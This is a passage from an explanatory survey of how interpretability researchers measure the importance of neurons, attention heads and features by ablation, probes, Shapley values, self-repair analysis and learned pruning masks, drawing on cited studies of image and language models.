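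Two members of the original team replied in the review by Barrett and colleagues that the link between selectivity and the largest drop on any class was significant but fairly weak, with a correlation of magnitude about 0.22. Some selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant, so selectivity alone is a poor way to find the critical ones. The two sides' measurements are compatible, because a selective unit can be vital to one class and barely affect the average across classes.

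A pruning score based on average loss would mark the bed unit as expendable. Removing it would barely change overall accuracy, but the network would be much worse for a user who needed it to recognise bedrooms. Meyes and colleagues saw the same variety in their digit network, where some units mattered for most classes, others for particular classes and some for none. Audio models can have specialised neurons too. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that silencing 26 neurons that responded specifically to classical music and jazz affected genre classification more than silencing random neurons did.

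Later work studied what a network needs in order to learn, rather than what it uses once trained. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that ablating units after training cannot show whether a network had to develop selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised selectivity during training. The answer may also depend on when one measures, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity was important in the first stages of training.

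### Information that a probe finds and ablation does not

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of a group of units to test what information they carry, whether or not the network uses it. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probes with ablation in four image networks: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

For each class and layer, they sorted the units by selectivity for the class and by average activation, and divided them into 16 equal groups. They trained a probe on each group, then set all the units in the group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

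Probes worked best on groups of units that responded either much more or much less to a class than to other images. Yet ablating the units that responded less to a class had no effect on the network's ability to identify it. Ablating units that were both highly selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In one AlexNet layer, removing this group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of classes, while "junco", a small bird, never fell more than 60 places in any layer.

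Hayne and colleagues suggest that this explains the weak correlations in the earlier dispute, because selectivity alone does not distinguish strongly active units from nearly silent ones. The index used in 2018 ignores this difference by design, so a unit with mean activations of 0.06 and 0.02 has the same selectivity, 0.5, as a unit with mean activations of 6 and 2.

However, ablation to zero probably exaggerates the role of activity, because it changes a highly active unit more than a quiet one. It may also miss what quiet units do. A unit that is nearly inactive on pictures of juncos hardly changes when it is set to zero. It may normally raise the score for another bird when that bird appears, but a test that uses only pictures of juncos cannot detect this. The units picked out by the probe could therefore be irrelevant to recognising juncos and still help the network avoid mistaking other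 birds for them.

### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

For language models, researchers must also choose whether the loss covers all of a text or only part of it. Mishra studied this choice in four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Two are distilled models, trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger model DeepSeek-R1, and the other two are ordinary instruction-following models of the same sizes.

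Mishra scored attention heads by mean ablation, using correctly solved problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. One set of scores used the loss on the reasoning tokens, and another used the loss on only the final-answer tokens, with the reasoning still in the prompt. Mishra then pruned the lowest-scoring heads and tested the models on over 500 new problems. For each model, Mishra chose the number of heads to prune so that pruning by the reasoning-token scores roughly halved the model's accuracy.

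| Model | Heads pruned | Intact accuracy | Points lost by scoring answers instead of reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 63.0% | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Instruct, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 74.0% | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| Distilled, 7B | 118 of 784 | 71.2% | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Instruct, 7B | 118 of 784 | 91.2% | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

Pruning heads by their importance to the answer tokens badly damaged both smaller models. The reasoning has usually stated the answer already, so the model only has to copy it. The loss on the answer tokens is therefore between 0.00009 and 0.0036, and removing most heads hardly changes it. In the distilled models, a single head accounted for at least 96% of the total importance.

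That head also ranked first when Mishra scored the reasoning tokens, so either target would be enough to find the single most important head. But pruning depends on the bottom of the ranking, where the answer-token scores contained almost no information. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.12 to 0.35 in the four models.

The copying problem cannot be the whole explanation. In a third version, Mishra scored the answer tokens after deleting the reasoning from the prompt. This made the answer harder to predict, raising the loss by 1.2 to 1.7, so heads had plenty of room to show an effect. In the two smaller models, pruning by these scores was still 27.6 and 35.9 points worse than pruning by reasoning tokens. A likely reason is that a pruned model must write its own reasoning before it can answer, and neither answer-based score measures whether it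 can. Formatting also accounted for some of the failures. After pruning by answer tokens, the smaller models gave an answer in a recognisable format only 56–64% of the time, compared with over 97% after pruning by reasoning tokens.

Which pruned model looks better also depends on the measure used to judge it. In the 7B instruct model, pruning by answer tokens gave lower average accuracy than pruning by reasoning tokens, even though its loss on the reasoning text was also lower.

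### Single neurons, groups and the choice of text

In Mishra's tests of MLP neurons, the instability came from the sample of text rather than the target. Only groups of about 100 neurons or more had similar rankings on two halves of the data.

Adding up single-neuron scores doesn't solve the problem. For each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the effect of ablating the whole group with the sum of the effects of ablating each neuron separately. All 50 sums were negative, which suggests that removing the neurons would improve the predictions, but removing the whole group made them worse in 45 cases. Mishra attributes this mismatch to effects that cancel one another. Measurement error may also contribute, since each single effect is smaller than the measurement floor, and a tiny bias repeated 100 times could change the sign of the sum.

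Mishra also tried to separate neurons and attention heads that matter specifically for reasoning from those that matter for text in general. To do this, Mishra took each one's importance on reasoning text and subtracted its importance on comparable text without reasoning. For heads, the rankings this produced on different halves of the data differed from each other about as much as they differed from the ordinary importance ranking, so the subtraction had left mostly noise.

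Mishra removed the top 1% of neurons by each ranking. The loss on reasoning rose by 0.42 when the "reasoning-specific" neurons were removed and by 0.70 when those with the highest ordinary importance were removed. Removing neurons by the ordinary ranking also raised the loss more at 5% and 10%. This is a good reason not to use the specific ranking to decide which neurons to protect during pruning. It is weaker evidence that no specialised neurons exist, because a ranking by importance for reasoning should put the neurons whose removal most damages reasoning at the top, whereas a specialised neuron would be distinguished by how little its removal damages other behaviour.

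*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. It compared each neuron's impact on 10,000 HellaSwag examples with its impact on 10,000 random inputs. Disabling the 28 neurons with the largest difference lowered performance by 17.8%. Disabling the 28 with the highest average impact, or 28 random neurons, had almost no effect.

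The comparison text may explain part of the disagreement. Random inputs can differ from a benchmark in format and style as well as in the skill it tests, so some of the 28 neurons may respond to the format or style of the questions. Mishra used more closely matched text, which removes these differences but leaves a smaller signal. The two studies also used different tasks and removed very different numbers of neurons (1% of the neurons in Mishra's model is about 2,500).

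Mishra's paper is a single-author preprint, and its firm results on pruning come from two 1.5-billion-parameter models and one set of mathematics problems. The larger models had only three repetitions each, and the effect in the distilled 7B model changed sign from one repetition to another. The method scores heads by mean ablation but prunes them by setting their weights to zero, and this mismatch may cause some of the damage after pruning. But the mismatch applies equally to both targets, so it is unlikely to explain the gap of around 30 points between them.

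### Neurons that a model uses but would do better without

In the example with two questions, the neuron pushed the model towards one answer even when that answer was wrong. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons of this kind. They suspected that some neurons respond to patterns that worked on the training data but cause errors on new tasks.

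Ali and colleagues scored each MLP neuron by integrated gradients, scaling its weights from zero up to their actual values. The target was the score of the model's own top answer, right or wrong, averaged over ten examples. They then removed the highest-scoring neurons from one layer only, whereas pruning usually removes the lowest-scoring ones, and accuracy rose. The table shows accuracy in per cent for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

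| Task | Intact model | Random neurons removed | Highest-scoring neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (NLI) | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 44.9 | 44.1 | 49.7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 88.6 | 88.7 | 93.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 70.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Cause and effect (Balanced COPA) | 70.8 | 66.0 | 74.4 |

Three newer models also improved on every task tested, by up to 10 points. Removing random neurons did not bring the same gains, so the attribution scores were not simply wrong about these neurons. The scores were meant to find neurons that support the model's chosen answer, which may not be the correct one, so a neuron can strongly influence what a model does and still lower its accuracy.

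But the scores alone could not identify the harmful neurons, because in some layers removing the highest-scoring neurons made the model worse. Ali and colleagues therefore tried removing between 5% and 40% of the neurons from each layer in turn, and kept the combination of layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy on a small sample. Unlike the scoring step, this search needs the correct answers. For a model with 32 layers, it compares 256 combinations on about ten questions, so many combinations must tie and the choice depends partly on luck. The model also improved on separate test questions, so the whole effect is unlikely to be luck.

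The explanation based on misleading training patterns is less certain, because higher accuracy after pruning does not show what the removed neurons responded to. On yes-or-no questions, for example, pruning might only correct a tendency to answer "yes" too often. Testing that would require measuring the neurons' effects separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no".

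## Why can neurons matter together but not singly?

The effect of removing a neuron depends on which other neurons are still working. Removing either of two neurons alone can have no effect even though the network fails when both are removed. It is also possible for two neurons to each have a large effect when removed alone but none when removed together. In language models, later layers may also behave differently when an earlier part is missing, which hides some of the damage.

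### Redundancy and cancellation

The capped sum from the first section, y = min(1, a₁ + a₂), is an example of redundancy, and the difference y = a₁ − a₂ is an example of cancellation. Both activations equal 1 in each example, so the difference is 0. The table shows how y changes when an experimenter sets one or both activations to zero, and then gives three scores for the two neurons.

| | y = min(1, a₁ + a₂) | y = a₁ − a₂ |
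|---|---|---|
| Change on removing neuron 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Change on removing neuron 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Change on removing both | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and −1 |
| Shapley value (explained below) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and −1 |

If a pruning algorithm measures the removal effects in the capped sum once and deletes every neuron that scores zero, it deletes both neurons and the output falls from 1 to 0. If it deletes one neuron and then measures again, it finds that the other now has a removal effect of 1 and keeps it. This may partly explain why Molchanov and colleagues got better results from rankings that they updated at every step. Re-scoring by gradient times activation is less safe here, because the remaining sum is exactly at the cap, where the slope is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. With integrated gradients, the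 algorithm would keep both neurons, although one would be enough.

In the cancelling network, an algorithm that ranks neurons by the size of their effects keeps both, although it could delete the pair without changing the output. Re-scoring after each deletion does not help, because the algorithm never deletes the first neuron. The signed effects, −1 and +1, add up to zero, which is the correct effect of deleting both, so the algorithm goes wrong by discarding the signs. Deleting the pair is safe only if the two activations are equal on every input, not just on the calibration data.

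Redundancy can be extreme in real models. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models. Masking any one, two or three of them did mild harm, but masking all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes six neurons that make a model follow "an" with a vowel, and these lose their redundancy more gradually. With most other neurons in their layers silenced, removing any one of the six left the divergence from the model's normal predictions at 0.06 to 0.07. Removing a particular pair raised it to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing just one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

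A large network does not have to be redundant. In Segee and Carter's sine-wave experiments, a network with 180 weights was about as sensitive to losing a single weight as its pruned version with 62. Removing any one of several weights from the larger network added an error at least as large as the typical size of the sine wave.

### Restoring and removing give opposite signs

One number can summarise how two units combine. If f(1, 0) is the output with only the first unit working, f(0, 0) the output with neither, and so on, the interaction is

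I = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

The interaction I is −1 for the capped sum, 0 for the cancelling pair and +1 for the product y = a₁a₂, which needs both neurons. If both units start silenced and are then restored, I is the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains. If units are instead removed from the intact network, the sign reverses, and the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages is −I. Restoring redundant units together therefore gains less than the sum of their separate gains, and removing them together does more damage than the sum of their separate damages.

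In Meyes and colleagues' digit network, the pairs that did more damage together than separately fit this pattern. Interactions may also help explain why the single-neuron effects in Mishra's groups added up to the wrong sign.

The sign matters for interpreting a study of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that ablating two features (learned patterns of activation) together had 74% of the summed effect of ablating them separately, and that the figure for three features was 59%. The paper attributes this to redundancy, but redundancy of the capped-sum kind would push the figure above 100%. The product gives a joint effect below the sum, because losing either neuron already destroys the output. Two features that form successive steps of one computation would also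 have a joint effect below the sum.

### Shapley values

An image network with 17,216 filters has about 148 million pairs to test, and testing pairs would still miss the group of four critical neurons in the Llama models. The Shapley value takes groups of every size into account. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a joint reward among the players of a game.

Imagine switching on a network's units one at a time in a random order and recording how much performance changes as each one joins. A unit's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the capped sum, whichever neuron comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each averages ½. The general formula is

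φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where n is the number of units, S runs over every set of units that excludes *i*, and V(S) is the performance with only the units in S working. The binomial coefficient C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size, so every size of set gets equal weight. The ordinary removal effect is the single term in which S contains all the other units, and its weight is only 1/n.

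No other formula has all four of these properties. A unit that never changes performance scores zero, and interchangeable units score the same. If the performance measure is a sum of two measures, each unit's score is the sum of its scores under the two. The scores satisfy completeness, with the fully ablated network as the baseline.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this to convolutional filters, using mean ablation without retraining. An exact calculation would require testing every subset of filters, which is impossible, so they used three shortcuts:

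- They sampled random orders instead of going through all of them.
- They removed filters from the full network in each sampled order, and stopped measuring once performance fell below a threshold. All later filters in that order counted as having no effect.
- They wanted only the top 100 filters, so they kept sampling only those whose place above or below the cutoff was still uncertain.

In SqueezeNet, a small network with 2,976 filters, the third shortcut reduced the samples needed from around 100,000 per filter to under 10,000 for most filters. Stopping early gave roughly another tenfold reduction. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from the fuller sampling. Ghorbani and Zou still regard the computation as the method's main drawback, though they say it requires about as much as conductance does.

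They then used Shapley values to score the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs. Removing the top 10 filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, about twice as many had to be removed to do similar damage. When filters were scored for their effect on accuracy for pictures of carousels, removing the top 10 by Shapley value left 20% accuracy on those pictures, compared with 64% for the top 10 by conductance. Ranking by Shapley value was also a more effective way to find filters critical to particular classes than removing filters one at a time or ranking them by weight size.

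This comparison tests groups of filters, so a score that averages over many partly silenced networks should have an advantage over one based on single removals. That doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting the effect of removing one filter. Three toy networks, all with activations of 1 and the same Shapley values, illustrate this.

| Network | Damage from losing either neuron | Damage from losing both | Shapley value of each |
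|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a₁ + a₂) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (a₁ + a₂)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a₁a₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A neuron with a Shapley value of 0.5 could therefore have a perfect substitute, contribute half of the network's performance, or be essential to the network.

Training can change how many filters have substitutes. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, and its filters' Shapley values were closer to zero. Removing almost half of its filters, lowest-scoring first, did little harm, but removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still ruined its performance.

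### What one neuron's information leaves out

Some importance scores measure how much information a neuron's activation gives about the correct class, a quantity called mutual information. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) tested such scores by cumulative ablation, setting more and more neurons to zero in order of their scores while tracking accuracy. They chose this method because removing single neurons often changed accuracy too little to show whether a ranking was good. Their networks classified digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, and they averaged each result over 35 or 50 training runs.

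In networks with ReLU units, removing the most informative neurons of a layer generally did the most damage. When neurons were ranked across all layers, this relationship weakened or reversed. Neurons in later layers were individually more informative but also more redundant, so removing the least informative neurons first meant starting with the indispensable neurons of the first layer. Amjad and colleagues suggest that this explains why Morcos and colleagues found that informative neurons mattered so little.

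Redundancy differed between two layers of the CIFAR-10 networks. In the third hidden layer, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, and keeping only those 70 preserved it. In the fourth hidden layer, 100 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but about 250 had to be removed before the network lost its ability to classify. The number of neurons needed to preserve a behaviour can therefore be very different from the number that must be removed to destroy it.

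Mutual information gives two identical neurons the same high score, although the network could do without one if the other's outgoing weights were adjusted. It can also miss neurons that are informative only as a pair. Suppose two neurons are on or off at random, and the correct class is 1 when exactly one of them is on. Knowing the state of one neuron leaves the class at fifty-fifty, so each scores zero, yet the two states together determine the class. Ablation detects this pair because fixing either neuron at 0 makes the answer wrong half the time.

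More recent measures compare the information two units duplicate with the information they carry only jointly, called synergy. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks attention heads in three language models, and expert blocks in a fourth, by the balance between redundancy and synergy. Ablating the most synergistic units first did more damage than ablating units in random order. Adding noise to the most redundant units did the least harm. However, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out, these rankings use only pairs because the full calculation is intractable. They could miss information that three or more heads carry jointly.

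### Later layers compensate for a missing part

The spare neuron in the capped sum has the same activation whether or not its partner is working, but some parts of a language model change their activity when other parts are ablated.

Researchers measure this by comparing a component's direct and total effects on the answer's logit. The direct effect is the amount the component's own output adds to the logit through the residual stream. The total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and later components react. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2. Later components make up the other 0.3, and Rushing and Nanda call this compensation self-repair.

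In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, one at a time, by resampling from 15 other prompts. They used 1,209 prompts that the model could complete with the right fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

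Two responses accounted for much of the difference. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 increased its own contribution to the answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely word also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the reduction caused by ablation. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of the network, which would favor robustness, but they did not test this.

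Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data, and repeated the test on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so dividing by the new factor S′ amplifies everything that remains:

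change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. S/S′ also depends on the ablation baseline. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the ratio was above 1 for every token with zero ablation and for about 91% with resampling.

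Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that were already offsetting the head's effect. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The remaining 0.7 counts as self-repair, although no other unit has replaced the head's contribution. A few neurons can be responsible for much of this. In Llama-7B, the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, but in over 40% of cases a single one made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

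Recent studies suggest that such opposition is common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 is exact opposition. In Llama 3.1 8B, weakening a layer's output weakened the next layer's opposition. When the researchers removed the output completely, some early layers wrote something similar to it instead. GPT-2 has backup heads but did not show this reversal, so reversal cannot explain all self-repair.

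*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair reflects opposition already present in the intact model. In indirect object identification, all seven heads that followed the paper's predicted relationship were counterweights.

This kind of repair can run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another. The backup response grew while the heads that suppress copying weakened. By the tenth removal, those heads had almost stopped suppressing copying, so there was little suppression left to release. Removing a head from the intact model may therefore have a smaller effect than removing the same head late in pruning.

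### Did the network depend on the repaired part?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that produces it in the intact network or the ones that would take over if that component were removed. Their two toy networks show why measuring the effect of removing a component cannot answer this question. In both networks, unit x copies the input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f comes from a later part of the network.

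| Later part | Output with x working | Output with x at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f = −x | 0 | 0 |
| Backup: f = 0 if x is working, u if not | u | u |

In both networks, the direct effect of x is u and its total effect is zero. In the erasure network, x has no influence on the output even when the network is intact, because f always cancels it. In the backup network, x produces the whole output and f is zero unless x fails, so it is reasonable to say that this network uses x, although x is not necessary. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by measuring f when they are intact, since f is negative in the erasure network and zero in the backup network.

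The size of a component's direct effect therefore does not establish whether the component matters to the final answer. Early layers in Chinchilla had almost no direct effect but large total effects, because later layers build on their output. Opposing direct and indirect effects also create the conditions in which Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching fails.

Rushing and Nanda expect most searches for circuits to work despite self-repair. Repair is usually incomplete, and some components matter so much more than others that they stand out even when ablation underestimates them. Components close to the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified.

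### Finding units that single tests miss

Re-scoring the remaining units after removing some can reveal backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on the eight known backup heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. When it ranked heads by single ablation in the intact model, a randomly chosen backup head outscored a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, little better than chance. When it removed the three main name mover heads and ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance grew, the figure rose to 94%. This method requires knowing which heads to remove first.

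Yavuz avoided that requirement by testing every subset of a small group of neurons. Different subsets were often enough to produce the same answer, especially when the model had low confidence in it. But the number of subsets doubles with every added neuron, so this works only for small groups.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) instead tested selected pairs of features from cross-layer transcoders, which are trained to replace a model's MLP layers and express their computation in many rarely active features. Patching one feature at a time often had no effect at all. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had a measurable effect, so the rest could not be ranked.

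Their basic method ranks features by a form of attribution patching. A second version looks again at features near the cutoff and measures how each combines with eight features that are already safely included. It calculates

synergy = recovery with both − recovery with the first alone − recovery with the second alone,

which corresponds to the interaction I in the restoring direction. A feature with positive synergy moves up the ranking. The table shows how far the predictions diverged from the original model's on indirect object identification, depending on how many features Chen and colleagues kept for each prompt. Lower is better.

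| Ranking | Llama, 50 | Llama, 100 | Llama, 200 | Gemma, 50 | Gemma, 100 | Gemma, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Attribution with synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Considering synergy lowered the divergence by about 0.1 with 50 features and made no difference with 200. The gain is small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.4 to 0.6, but it could still be real if it was consistent on the same prompts. On Gemma, patching single features did just as well at the smallest size.

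One rescued feature in Llama responds to words that begin with "J". Its synergy was 0.156 with a feature for given names and −0.375 with a feature for "Jacob". The negative value suggests that the "J" and "Jacob" features carry overlapping information. The ranking ignores negative values, so it can rescue features that work together but doesn't penalize keeping two that duplicate each other.

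## Does a pruned network that still works show what the full network used?

Scores for single units miss the effects of combinations, and scoring selected pairs captures only some of them. Researchers can instead search directly for a small set of units that preserves the network's output when they silence all the others. The small network that remains may produce that output in a different way from the full network, because silencing some units changes the input to others. A successful search therefore doesn't show that the full network was using exactly those units.

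### The smallest set that keeps the output

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, call this search the pruning objective. For an input x, the goal is to find the mask *m* that minimises

L(Φ(x), Φ(x; m ⊙ a)), with at most κ entries of *m* equal to 1.

Here Φ(x) is the intact network's output, *a* is the list of activations, and m ⊙ a multiplies each activation by its mask entry. L measures the difference between the two outputs, and κ is the number of units allowed to remain.

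A small network based on Mozer and Smolensky's rule-and-exception task shows how the best mask can mislead. Its output should be 1 when inputs A and B are both on or both off. Units a and b copy the inputs, and two later units handle the two cases:

r = max(0, a + b − 1), e = max(0, 1 − a − b), y = r + e.

When both inputs are on, a, b and r have activation 1, e has activation 0, and the output comes entirely from r. Keeping a, b and r preserves that output, but so does keeping e alone. With a and b silenced, e receives the same signal as if both inputs were off, so it switches on and supplies the missing 1. The smallest set that works is therefore e alone, the only unit that was inactive in the intact network.

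### Learning a mask by gradient descent

A network with *n* units has 2ⁿ possible masks, far too many to test. Mask learning replaces each entry in the mask with a gate that can take values between 0 and 1. Mozer and Smolensky left such gates at 1, but mask learning adjusts them by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. One part of the training loss keeps the output close to the full network's output, and another pushes the gates towards zero.

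Distillation guided routing, which Yulong Wang and colleagues published in 2018, learns a separate set of gates λ for each image by minimising

L(Φ(x), Φ(x; λ ⊙ a)) + γ Σᵢ |λᵢ|, with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The constant γ sets the penalty for keeping gates open. According to Khakzar and colleagues, this method could switch off about 87% of VGG-16 and keep its prediction.

The penalty depends on the sum of the gates, so ten gates at 0.1 add the same penalty as one gate at 1. If many gates end up at small values, rounding them to zero may change the output that training had preserved. The formula also lets a gate rise above 1, which makes a unit more active than normal.

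The hard concrete distribution, which Christos Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2018, produces gates that are often exactly 0 or 1. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, use a version in which each gate has one trainable number, log α. At each training step, the program draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes the gate *z*:

s = σ(⅔ · log(u/(1 − u)) + log α),

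z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second line stretches this range slightly at both ends and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so extreme values of *s* become exactly 0 or 1. When log α is 0, about 3% of draws close the gate fully and 3% open it fully. When log α is −4, about 92% of draws close it fully. The number of open gates changes in jumps, but the probability that a gate is open changes smoothly with log α, so gradient descent can reduce that probability.

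### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues use these gates to find circuits in language models. They put the gates on edges, the connections that carry one component's output to the input of a later component. A closed gate does not deliver zero. It delivers the earlier component's output on a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with another name:

input to component i = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ],

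where yⱼ is component *j*'s output on the original prompt and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted one. Closing a gate is therefore counterfactual ablation of a single connection. The loss combines the divergence from the full model's predictions with a term that pushes the share of closed gates towards a target. Training had trouble reaching high sparsity (a large share of closed gates) with edge gates alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added gates that remove all of a component's outgoing edges at once.

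After training, a threshold such as 0.5 turns every gate into 0 or 1. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) instead sets the threshold to remove about 98% of the edges. The paper warns that the remaining edges may not form an unbroken path from the start of the model to its output.

Edge Pruning can take interactions into account because it trains all the gates together, whereas edge attribution patching scores each edge with all the others in place. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates, using sentences they had not used to find the circuit. Its circuit matched the full model as well as the next-best method's circuit did, with 2.65 times fewer edges.

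They also tested Edge Pruning on two networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. A tool called Tracr had compiled these networks from short programs, one that reverses a list and one that calculates the proportion of x's among the symbols so far. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. This is good evidence that learned masks can find a real mechanism, but a compiled network probably has few of the backup routes that a trained network may contain.

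### Units that pruning switched on

Khakzar and colleagues built a deliberately bad greedy algorithm to test whether pruning keeps units that were inactive in the original network. The algorithm repeatedly calculates each unit's first-order Taylor score, |a · ∂Φ/∂a|, and removes the units with the lowest scores, except those that score exactly zero. Inactive units score zero, so an ordinary algorithm would remove them first. This one leaves them in place, and they may switch on as other units are removed.

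The researchers applied the method to VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the units for each image. About 69% of the kept units had been inactive in the intact network. With distillation guided routing, about 8% had been inactive when all gates started at 1. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the kept units overlapped less with the originally active units.

The starting value probably matters because it affects how the gates learn. If every gate starts at 1, an inactive unit's gate has no immediate effect on the output, so only the penalty acts on it and it starts to close. Random gates disturb the network, so some normally inactive units may already be active when training begins.

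The 69% figure shows that a network can keep its output while relying on units that were originally inactive. It does not estimate how often ordinary pruning goes wrong, because the algorithm deliberately protects inactive units. The 8% figure is more relevant to a method that researchers use, and the problem was much smaller there.

As an alternative, Khakzar and colleagues select units by their contribution to the output. One version uses integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Another uses the same Taylor score as the greedy algorithm and keeps the highest-scoring units. It differs from the greedy algorithm only in that it calculates the scores once, in the intact network, instead of after each removal, and does not protect inactive units. Because both methods use the same score, the experiment does not show that contribution scores are better than pruning scores.

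Both versions avoid inactive units by construction because they give each one a score of zero, so Khakzar and colleagues needed other evidence that the selected units were the right ones. They generated images that produced the strongest output when all other units were silenced. For a photograph of figs, with 98% of units silenced, the contribution methods produced images with recognisable figs, while the greedy algorithm and the gates with random starting values produced images that looked like noise. Gates that started at 1 did not produce such noise.

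In another test, the researchers ranked pixels by tracing gradients from the output through the selected units. They then deleted the highest-ranked pixels and retrained a network on the damaged images, which should sharply reduce accuracy if the ranking is good. On CIFAR-10, a summary measure of accuracy was 0.57 to 0.58 with this method and 0.72 to 0.74 when the same two scores ranked pixels directly. This supports scoring neurons instead of pixels, but the test did not include units selected by pruning. The researchers also kept the unselected units at their original activations instead of silencing them, so the test does not show that the selected units could produce the output by themselves.

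### Can an inactive unit contribute?

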